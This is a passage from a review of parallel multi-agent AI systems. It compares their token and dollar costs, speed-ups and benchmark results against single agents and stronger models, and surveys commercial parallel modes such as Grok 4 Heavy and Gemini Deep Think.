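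The way a group is organised also affects how varied its proposals are. Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08 for variety, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. A model that graded the proposals gave the junior researchers' more varied work a slightly lower grade, 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5 for the experts.

Chen and colleagues found two ways to preserve variety. Discussions started with more variety when agents wrote down their own ideas before reading anyone else's, and agents who worked in subgroups criticised one another's ideas more in the later rounds. Separate teams of ten are isolated in a similar way, because a mistake that spreads through one team's forum can't reach the other nine teams.

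## What parallel agents cost in tokens, money and time

Five agents rarely cost exactly five times as much as one, and they almost never finish in a fifth of the time. The cost depends largely on how much text each agent must reread at every step, while the time depends on how much of the work has to happen in order.

### The bill for one agent

Providers charge more for a token that the model writes than for one it reads, six times as much in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet written tokens are usually a small part of an agent's bill, because an agent works in a loop, as Diogo explains in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me* (2026). The model reads its context and requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model reads everything again. If the context starts with b tokens and each step adds c more, then over T steps the model reads

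total input = bT + cT(T − 1)/2

An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 per step reads about 7 million tokens in 100 steps. Doubling the steps more than triples the total, to about 24 million. In a coding test by the software company LogRocket, a single agent wrote 73,000 tokens over 123 turns but read 9.8 million, or about 80,000 per turn. The run cost $7.71.

It would have cost far more without prompt caching. When a model processes a token, it computes intermediate values that depend only on that token and the text before it. The provider can store these values and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. If text near the start of a prompt changes, the model has to recompute the values for everything after the change.

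Guildwise HQ's *Tag every agent run before the invoice arrives* (2026) lists Anthropic's cache prices as multiples of the ordinary input price. Writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times that price if it is stored for five minutes and twice that price if it is stored for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the ordinary price. Sending the same instructions ten times within five minutes therefore costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times as much as sending them once without caching, instead of 10 times as much. Caching instructions that are sent only once adds 25% to their cost. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the input price for cache writes on GPT-5.6 and later models.

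Even at these prices, cached text can make up most of the bill. Ward (2026), in *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens*, itemised one run of an agent that plans software work. The agent read 8.7 million tokens from the cache and wrote 1.2 million to it. The writes cost as much as 1.47 million ordinary input tokens, and the reads as much as 0.87 million. Fresh input and output together added 0.07 million, or 3% of the total cost. Ward prices output tokens the same as input tokens. If output costs five times as much, the share of cached text falls from 97% to about 92%.

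Some tools, such as web search, carry a separate charge for each use.

### What extra copies add

A parallel system costs the sum of these charges over all its agents, plus the cost of selecting or writing the final answer. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch prices, an attempt at a short maths problem that writes 20,000 tokens costs $0.60, so eight attempts cost $4.80. A synthesis step that reads 4,000 tokens from each attempt and writes 10,000 tokens adds $0.46. The total is $5.26, almost nine times the price of one attempt. Caching saves almost nothing here because the attempts share only the short problem.

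Prompt caching saves more when the agents start from a long shared prompt. Without caching, running eight agents that each need the same 20,000 tokens of instructions would cost the full price of 160,000 tokens. If one request caches the instructions before the other seven start, the cost falls to the equivalent of 39,000 full-price tokens. Each agent then adds text that the others can't reuse. Subagents share less from the beginning because their briefs differ.

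Batching makes parallel attempts cheaper for whoever runs the chips. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If the chip advances eight attempts by one token each in the same pass, it fetches the parameters once instead of eight times. Eight batched attempts can therefore take much less chip time than eight run one after another, although they contain as many tokens.

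The saving stops when the chip runs out of memory or computing capacity, since each attempt needs memory for its own stored values. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reached this limit in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) when they ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The chip lacked the memory to process simultaneous requests together, so the requests were queued, and the researchers had to estimate the parallel times from separate runs.

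Customers who pay by the token benefit from batching only if the provider lowers its prices. Diogo argues that re-reading cached context, the largest cost for many developers, costs the provider "close to nothing". That is probably too strong for long contexts, since the stored values take up memory and the model has to read them for every new token. Still, a team's bill can overstate the computation behind it.

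Some systems run copies in parallel at every step instead of once per task, so the extra reading adds up faster. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studied small models that operate a computer from screenshots. In one design, a planner proposed several next steps, a judge chose one and another model carried it out. Adding proposals increased token use by a larger percentage than it increased the success rate. A single agent with no separate planner did better on far fewer tokens, partly because the planner often left out something the next model needed.

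### Messages between agents

A message between agents may be one line long, but the recipient has to reread its whole context to act on it. In *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other*, SoluTerminal (2026) examined a week of its own coding-agent use. Turns that began with another agent's message accounted for 57% of the weighted tokens, and turns that a person started accounted for about 20%. The median message reached an agent with a context of about 500,000 tokens.

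When an agent with 500,000 tokens of context receives a message, even just a notice that a job is done, it has to read the whole context again. At Anthropic's prices, reading it from the cache costs as much as 50,000 uncached input tokens. If the cached copy expired while the agent was waiting, caching the context again costs as much as 625,000.

Long-lived agents are expensive because their contexts keep growing. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by a developer who writes as rulestack, describes a single prompt that kept a team of agents busy for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived teammates used 2.34 billion of those tokens, about two-thirds. A new subagent for each job would have started with a short context, but would have had to find out things that a long-lived teammate already knew.

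Bills like these are unusual, which is why people write about them. Claude Code Docs' *Manage costs effectively* reports that companies spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and that 90% of users stay below $30. It lists running several copies at once as one reason costs vary.

Large groups of agents may also spend tokens on work that nobody uses. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build computer games. The share of proposed code changes that made it into the game was lower in larger groups, and it fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the rejected changes may have been useful as experiments, but Anthropic judged the finished games bad.

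### Fifty web applications, with and without a team

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the benchmarking group Vals AI, compares the cost of single agents and teams on recent models. Vals AI had OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Browser agents then tested each application by clicking through it, and the score is the share of tests that passed.

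Each model worked alone and as a lead agent with up to five subagents at a time, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. Both lead agents had the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, and combine and check the results. Subagents couldn't start their own subagents. The task, working environment and grading were otherwise the same.

| Model and effort | Setup | Score | Mean cost per app | Median time |
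|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | One agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | One agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | One agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | One agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

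Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Of the four pairs tested, only Sol at medium effort showed a statistically significant gain from using a team, of 7.3 points (p = 0.005, 95% interval 2.3 to 12.4 points). That gain is unlikely to be due to chance, even with four tests. If teams made no difference, at least one of four independent comparisons would give so low a p-value only about 2% of the time.

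Teams may still have helped in the other three results. For Opus at maximum effort, the interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3, so the true gain could be as large as Sol's. At medium effort, a single Opus agent already passed 91.5% of the tests, which left little room for improvement.

Most of the extra money went on cached input. Each subagent kept its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, and the harness resent both with every model call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and their lead read 17 million, while the single agent read 55 million. One of these teams ran out of time while still checking its work. Vals AI estimated that team's cost at about $189 and included the estimate in the average.

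The two models also organised their teams differently. Sol's lead agent divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead agent usually began by writing a document on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. Each wave had to wait for the previous one to finish, so Opus's teams took longer than its single agents, 2.3 times as long at maximum effort. The extra testing may have improved quality, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

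Vals AI ran each of the eight setups only once. The comparison across 50 applications allows for luck on individual applications, but it doesn't measure how often the same team would succeed when building the same application again. Running times are more vulnerable to chance, since a busy provider could slow every application in a setup. Web applications also divide naturally into parts such as a database and an interface, which favours teams.

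### How long the user waits

Any parallel system takes at least as long as its critical path. ThreadWeaver measures that path in tokens, which leaves out other delays for the user, such as slow websites and queues for a chip.

For a limited number of agents, Amdahl's law takes a longer form. If a share p of the work divides evenly among n agents, the best possible result is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

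If a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 80% of it can run in parallel, five agents need at least 36 minutes, with 20 for the sequential part and 16 for the rest. The speed-up is therefore at most about 2.8 times. This limit rises to about 3.6 times with ten agents and can't exceed 5 however many are added.

A real team usually does worse. If one of the five parts takes 30 minutes instead of 16, the job takes 50 minutes and the speed-up falls to 2. If the lead agent also spends ten minutes writing briefs and joining the parts, the speed-up falls below 1.7. Sol's team at maximum effort finished 1.4 times as fast as its single agent. With five subagents, Amdahl's law would give that speed-up if 35% of the work ran in parallel. The comparison is loose because the team also did more work in total.

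### Assigned tasks and self-chosen tasks

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents obey this law. It treats a team as a distributed system, a group of computers that work on one job and exchange messages. On this view, teams should gain the most speed on tasks with many independent parts, and a central coordinator should prevent conflicts between agents but make the team more vulnerable to a slow member. The study came out as a preprint in March 2026 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that November.

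The preprint describes three programming jobs: a library of maths functions, an analysis of simulated data and a picture drawn in code. Each job had 20 subtasks with tests and came in three versions. In the highly parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent; in the mixed version, 10 formed a chain and 10 were independent; and in the serial version, 16 depended on one another. The teams had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

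In the first experiment, the researchers assigned every subtask in advance. They set p at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three versions, which limits five agents to speed-ups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. The measured speed-ups followed the predicted order, and the serial jobs gained almost nothing. On the highly parallel jobs, speed-ups fell significantly below the limit, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Only the Claude teams showed no significant shortfall.

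In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and exchanged messages as they worked. The table gives medians over all runs. Its last row is the ratio of a team's token use to a single agent's, minus the speed-up.

| | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.6 s | 1.4 s |
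| Token multiple minus speed-up | 0.02 | 1.17 |

A speed-up of 0.88 means that the self-organised teams typically took longer than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished files, and started on functions before the code those functions relied on existed. They also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. If every agent talks to every other, five agents have ten pairs to coordinate and ten agents have 45.

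These teams waited less for slow members, as predicted, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work. This saved about a second per round, which was too little to make up for the conflicts.

The assigned teams also wasted tokens on serial work, using an average of 5.8 times as many as one agent while finishing only 1.13 times as fast. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

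The results for assigned teams are close to a best case for a lead agent, because the researchers knew every dependency and the team used no time or tokens on planning. A lead agent has to use both to make a plan that may be wrong. That may be part of why Opus's lead, which planned at length, took so long.

Wang and colleagues' agents scored higher with a shared forum than under a manager, but their task suited self-organisation better. Each agent was trying to improve a complete solution, so the agents could work on separate copies and borrow from the best one. The self-organised teams that did poorly here had to produce different pieces of one program, where two agents working on the same piece get in each other's way.

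Mieczkowski and colleagues also name energy use as a drawback of teams, but they measured only tokens. Token counts are a poor measure of energy use because reading a cached token takes far less computation than writing a new one.

### The slowest agent and the first to finish

A system that needs every agent's result has to wait for the slowest one. If each agent has a 10% chance of running unusually long, at least one of five will do so 41% of the time. The same is true of independent attempts, as well as subagents, if the system waits for all of them before it votes or combines their answers.

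Zhang and colleagues measured how widely the times vary by running three teams at once on each task in GAIA, the benchmark of assistant tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each team had a lead agent and four specialised agents, and worked on the whole task independently.

| GAIA level | Fastest team | Second | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 125 s | 202 s | 301 s |
| 2 | 209 s | 311 s | 474 s |
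| 3 (hardest) | 360 s | 478 s | 622 s |

The researchers tried two ways of using the three teams. In one, a model waited for all three teams to finish, then wrote a synthesis of their answers and records. Compared with a single team, this method solved about three more of the 53 tasks at level 1, five more of the 86 at level 2 and one more of the 26 at level 3. It cost 2.5 to 3.4 times as much as a single team and generally took longer at levels 1 and 2, the easier two.

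In the other, the system returned the first answer and stopped the remaining teams. With three teams, it finished 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as a single team and solved about as many tasks, for 1.7 to 1.8 times the cost. The cost didn't triple because each team ran for less time than a single team usually would. If spending is steady over a run, k teams that stop when the first one finishes cost about k divided by the speed-up, relative to one team, so three teams with a speed-up of 1.7 cost about 1.8 times as much. Five teams finished 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as one, for 2.2 to 2.6 times the cost.

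Taking the first answer is safe only if quick runs are as accurate as slow ones. They were in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but not on the easiest GAIA tasks in a similar experiment by Xu and colleagues. If a reliable test exists, the system can instead take the first answer that passes it.

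## Parallel agents compared with one agent or a stronger model on the same budget

The budget for five agents could instead pay for one agent that works much longer, or for a single run of a stronger model. Whether a team is worth using depends on how well it performs against those alternatives at the same cost.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

In a fair comparison, both sides have the same tools and tasks, and every call counts towards the budget, including the calls that choose the final answer. To isolate the effect of using several agents, both sides must also use the same model. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Many compare a team with a single attempt that used a fraction of the tokens. Others handicap the single agent, as Moonshot did when it compared its swarm with an agent that had no way to deal with a full context window.

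The number of tasks matters too. If one system solves 75% of tasks and another 80%, an experiment needs over 1,000 tasks per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both systems on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks.

The result can also depend on how the budget is measured. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) makes this point about input tokens, which account for most of the cost of running agents. Its own test limits how much each team may write, based on what a single agent wrote. A team can stay within that limit and still cost more than the single agent, because every member rereads its own context. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) instead tracks tokens per agent and finds that this number is lowest with about eight agents. Tokens per agent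 can fall because more agents share the work, even while the total number of tokens rises.

Which model does better on a fixed budget can depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens or dollars. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) paid $1.20 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, about 17 times as much. But an average maths answer from Opus cost only twice as much ($0.103 against $0.051), because Opus used far fewer tokens. Comparing the models on equal token budgets would have ignored Opus's higher price, while comparing only their token prices would have greatly overstated the savings from using Flash.

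### One model, with and without a team

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with six multi-agent systems, all using GPT-4.1 and the same tools and scoring. In each of three runs, every system attempted 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. Only one of the six, EvoAgent, beat the single agent, by 79.7% to 76.7%, and it did so in all three runs. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower than the single agent.

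Some of those five did very well on particular benchmarks. A debate system gained 9.7 points on HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks, but lost 2.0 points overall while using 1.39 times as many tokens. Another system, ChatEval, gained 22.3 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but still trailed overall while using 4.34 times as many tokens. The study did not equalize token use, so both systems had more computation than the baseline they trailed.

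The first version of *Do More Agents Help?*, from June, also tested a Claude Code-style system that creates its workflow while it runs. The system scored 66.7% on GAIA, more than 20 points above the best fixed team. The researchers reported this result separately from their controlled comparison, so differences in the model or harness may explain some of the lead. Having software design the team in advance seems to work less well. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that automatically generated teams consistently did worse than single agents and cost more.

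The result can also depend on the model. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) gave a team of three agents and a single agent the same limit on model calls for a set of olympiad maths problems. The team beat the single agent when both ran on gpt-oss-120b, but did significantly worse when both ran on Google's Gemma 4 31B. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) found similar pass rates for one and two agents in tests on operating a microscope, although pairs used up to 10,000 more tokens per test and exceeded their limits on time and calls more often.

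Parallel methods do better on short questions that need no tools. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared voting, debate and mixture-of-agents on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The study used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and estimated each method's computing time, including the time to move the model's parameters through memory. One attempt scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times that computing time, voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%.

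Each of these scores has a margin of error of about three points, so the gain over a single attempt is more certain than the order of the three methods. A small mixture-of-agents, with three first-layer answers and one model to combine them, scored 70.1%, achieving most of the gain at a much lower cost. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend a plain vote when the budget is below about three times the cost of one attempt.

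The extra computation helped most on harder questions. Across all the methods, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on questions the model usually got wrong, and from 94.4% to 96.6% on those it usually got right. But Llama 3.1 is an older model without a reasoning mode. These methods may add less to current models, which already check and revise their work within a single attempt.

### Why some tasks gain and others lose

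*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how results depend on the task. Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, a lead agent with subagents, agents that debate as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. The table gives average scores for three of these five structures.

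| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

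Debate scored highest on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). The average relative change from a single agent across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, because large gains in finance and large losses in Minecraft nearly cancelled out.

The transcripts suggest why those two tasks differ so much. On a question about a company merger, a lead agent assigned news and regulatory decisions to one subagent, company filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. A single agent worked through such sources in turn and in less depth. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item. The team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for thinking.

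The independent agents' poor results provide little evidence about voting or testing, because the system joined their outputs together without comparing them. Kim and colleagues also describe the systems as matched at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the matching probably covered only some of the tokens. One agent achieved 67.7 successes per unit of tokens and the lead-agent teams 21.5, at nearly the same success rate, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

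According to the study, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead agent 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the transcripts, and not counts of mistakes. Counted by failed tasks, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a factor of 1.18. The larger figures didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers' statistical model took other measures into account.

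Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop paying off once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The statistical model places the threshold at

0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17

standard deviations above the average single-agent score. The numerator is the estimated effect of adding agents, and its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could lie well above or below 45%. The six benchmarks don't follow the rule closely either. A lead agent hurt on command-line tasks, where single agents averaged only 34%, and debate helped slightly on office tasks, where they averaged 63%.

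Such a threshold can appear by chance. If a single agent gets lucky on a batch of tasks, the team's gain over it looks too small, and if it gets unlucky, the gain looks too large. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* avoids this by measuring each model's ability on a separate set of tasks. A high single-agent score is still a reason for caution about using a team, because it leaves little room to improve, but whether the task can be divided seems at least as important.

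### Extra attempts against a stronger model

Yang and colleagues tested whether a cheap model with more computation can replace a stronger one. They fixed a set of 350 tasks in advance and gave five low-cost models up to two or four times the token allowance of a single attempt. The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each task once. With the double allowance, a low-cost model made two attempts and a simple rule picked one. With the fourfold allowance, it made three attempts and then judged them itself. On tasks where an agent's actions can't be undone, the low-cost model drafted several plans but carried out only one.

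The table shows accuracy and average cost per task for Flash, the strongest of the five on most tasks.

| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, fourfold allowance | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (60) | 76.7%, $0.051 | 86.7%, $0.176 | 95.0%, $0.103 |
| Programming (100) | 99.0%, $0.013 | 96.0%, $0.077 | 93.0%, $0.028 |
| Workflows across apps (160) | 48.7%, $0.020 | 50.6%, $0.026 | 92.5%, $0.097 |
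| Command-line tasks (30) | 10.0%, $0.307 | 10.0%, $0.438 | 43.3%, $1.930 |

In maths, Flash with extra attempts was less accurate than Opus and, at DeepSeek's peak prices, cost more. At the off-peak rate, which is about half, Flash would cost $0.088 per problem, making it cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. Its gain over a single attempt, from 46 problems to 52, could be partly luck, since it wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

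In programming, Flash alone was as accurate as Opus and cost less. Opus's score rose to 99% once the researchers installed a software library that its programs needed. Making two attempts per task raised the score of GLM-5, another low-cost model, from 66% to 81%, but cost $0.212 per task. Switching from GLM-5 to Flash would have been better than paying for the second attempt.

The software that handled the attempts had a large effect on the scores. With the fourfold allowance, the five models' programming scores fell by an average of 8.6 points, mostly because the judging step often returned no usable choice. If the software had kept the first available program in those cases, scores would have risen by 3.6 points at the same cost. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests would have raised scores by 6.8 points and cut the cost by 12% to 49%.

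Results on the workflow tasks are harder to interpret. Two of the models failed to produce usable plans or choices in 117 and 159 of 160 runs, so their low scores mainly reflect a faulty procedure. Flash gained about two points from comparing plans, but that doesn't show what several complete attempts would achieve if each could start from a fresh copy of the apps.

Wunderlich and colleagues found a similar gap between two sizes of the same model. No method raised Llama 3.1 8B above 53% on MMLU-Pro, while the 70B version scored 64.3% with one attempt and used less computation than the most compute-intensive 8B setups. In the Vals AI test of web applications, one Opus agent at medium effort scored about the same as a team of GPT 6 Sol agents at maximum effort and cost less than half as much.

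Other evidence favors teams of agents. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that teams of small models consistently beat much larger single models on GAIA-style tasks, even when the larger models had the same kind of tool access. In an earlier comparison, where a scorer picked the best team, teams of cheap Qwen agents beat equally expensive runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on half the tasks.

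The studies disagree about where in a team a strong model helps most. In the small-agent study, performance depended mainly on the lead agent. Wunderlich and colleagues found that the models writing the answers mattered more than the model combining them. Mixture-of-agents scored 69.6% when large models wrote the answers and a small one combined them, but 52.9% when the roles were swapped. The tasks may explain the difference, because a lead agent on a research task decides what the others look for, whereas a model that combines finished answers to a multiple-choice question depends on the quality of those answers.

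### What a stronger model does differently

A stronger model can solve problems that a weaker one almost never solves. On the command-line tasks, four of the five low-cost models solved none in one attempt, while Opus solved 13 of 30. Suppose a strong model solves a problem in half of its attempts, and a weak one solves it in one of every thousand, at a tenth of the price per attempt. The weak model would need 693 attempts and a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer to match one attempt by the strong model, and those attempts would cost 69 times as much.

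Strong models also tend to vary less between runs, as GPT-6 Astra did on CWE-bench. They gain less from extra attempts, but the user can rely more on a single run.

A single agent also has all its evidence in one context. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence they all had pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, teams from most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of runs, so newer models may be better at bringing out facts that only some members have.

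Information theory gives a reason to expect this. By the data processing inequality, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. A single agent that made perfect use of all the evidence would therefore gain nothing from reading subagents' summaries of it. Real models overlook things in long contexts, so subagents with shorter contexts may do better.

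A developer pays to train a stronger model once, while a team costs extra on every request. If the stronger model costs $50 million more to train and answers each request for 10 cents less than an equally accurate team, the savings cover the extra training cost after 500 million requests. For a customer who can't train a model, a team may be the only way to get better results than the best model on sale gives alone.

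### One agent that works longer

Giving one agent more time avoids hand-offs, but its progress often slows. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, models repeatedly revised or built on their earlier answers. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of runs got stuck within the first four rounds, meaning that their later answers stayed within a small group of similar ones. Getting stuck does no harm if the answer is right, but in 15.4% of cases where two runs on the same question both got stuck, one had settled on only wrong answers while the other had found a right one.

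Switching between models during a run reduced the share of stuck runs by 21.2 percentage points. The runs also found right answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than the same number of independent attempts did. When one model gets stuck on an approach, another may not, and it can still use the first model's progress.

The results of asking a model to review its own work depend heavily on the method and the task. Wunderlich and colleagues found that repeated self-revision scored below a single attempt. In Yang and colleagues' workflow tests, Flash completed 55 of 160 tasks when it reviewed its progress after every two steps, compared with 78 when it did not. Yang and colleagues also cite a study in which higher reasoning effort gave agents equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. But in Sharma and Chopra's tests, refinement nearly always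 beat voting.

In maths, revising an answer and making parallel attempts improved Flash's score by about the same amount per dollar. One round of criticism and revision added 3.3 points for an extra 4.5 cents per problem, and three attempts with a judge added 10 points for an extra 12.5 cents. The gain from revision amounts to two problems, and on one of them Flash had given no answer the first time.

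### Naam's case against swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mostly makes a system faster. He thinks it does much less to help the system solve harder problems, and that this gain shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. He is arguing against the forecast that vast numbers of automated AI researchers working in parallel would set off runaway progress in AI. He thinks even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he concedes that the data are thin and the returns may change.

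In one of Naam's examples, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence about parallel agents, because a shortage of chips or of people's attention could have limited the number of experiments.

Arithmetic supports his view when the attempts are independent. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion is about 6.1 above it. Ten million times as many agents would therefore add only about 3.6 standard deviations.

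Agents that share findings test his argument better, because they can raise the average result as well as find a lucky outlier. Park and colleagues' teams often finished a game that single agents never finished, and Wang and colleagues' teams far outscored separate agents on formal proofs. Separate agents did badly on both problems, so teamwork did more than speed up the work.

But those gains came from small teams. In Wang and colleagues' tests, single teams of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a problem on which 16 agents agreed on the right answer while 64 split between two answers. These results support Naam's claim that returns diminish steeply within a single team, but not a general claim that parallel agents can't solve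 harder problems.

The most impressive example against his view is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the introduction to his essay, many people attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents. But one success doesn't show how much the swarm contributed and how much the underlying model did. Separating the two would require running the same model with fewer agents on the same total budget.

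The limits Naam describes may also apply mainly to agents that nobody trained to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that trained teams will replace those built from clever prompts, as has begun to happen with Kimi's lead agent. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* takes a position between Naam and his opponents. It expects automated research to produce an explosion of technology, but argues that the timing depends on how quickly people learn to use more research effort at once. Giansiracusa's *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026) goes further and says the frontier of AI lies in what many models can accomplish together.

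### When each choice makes sense

A stronger model is usually the better use of the budget when the cheaper model rarely succeeds or when the answer can't be checked. It is also safer where mistakes are hard to undo, as in the workflow tasks, because the system can't just discard a failed attempt.

Extra attempts by a cheap model make sense when it succeeds fairly often and there is a reliable test of success. The user can then run the stronger model only on the problems the cheap one fails. At Yang and colleagues' average prices for maths, trying Flash first and using Opus for the remaining 23% of problems would cost about $0.075 per problem, compared with $0.103 for Opus alone. The remaining problems are probably harder than average, but this approach still saves money as long as Opus solves them for less than about $0.22 each.

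A lead agent with subagents suits work that splits into separate searches, such as financial research. It also suits requests where the user would pay for a faster answer. Small teams that share findings suit long tasks in which one improvement leads to another and a scorer can recognise each improvement. One agent is the better starting point for work in which every step depends on the one before. If that agent keeps returning to the same answer, passing the work to a different model is likely to help more than giving the agent extra time.

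## Why laboratories and open-weight developers are adopting parallel modes

Between July 2025 and November 2026, xAI, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a mode that runs several agents on one request. The companies promoted these modes with benchmark scores and disclosed much less about how the agents work together. Developers of open-weight models released similar modes over the same period and usually described them in more detail.

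### Grok 4 Heavy and Deep Think

xAI announced Grok 4 Heavy on July 9, 2025, as part of a new subscription tier. xAI didn't state the number of agents, though a picture of the interface shows at least three, each with about ten minutes left to run. According to *Grok Raises Questions, Meta Poaches Talent, California Reframes AI Regulations*, the agents work independently, and xAI had published no model card (a document describing how a developer built and tested a model).

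The headline score was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts in more than 100 disciplines. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy. Tools therefore added 13.2 points and the extra agents about 5.8. xAI's announcement led with a higher figure, 50.7%, which covers only the questions without images.

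Later that month, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of Gemini using its Deep Think mode had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. On August 1, Google released a faster version to subscribers of its most expensive plan, AI Ultra. Google called the method "parallel thinking" but didn't disclose the number of parallel attempts or how the system merges them. Subscribers could send five prompts a day at first and ten later, according to InfoQ (2025).

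TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google’s Most Advanced AI Model to Date* lists its scores beside those of the standard model.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.2% | 87.6% |
| IMO 2025 | 31.6% | 60.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0% | 99.2% |

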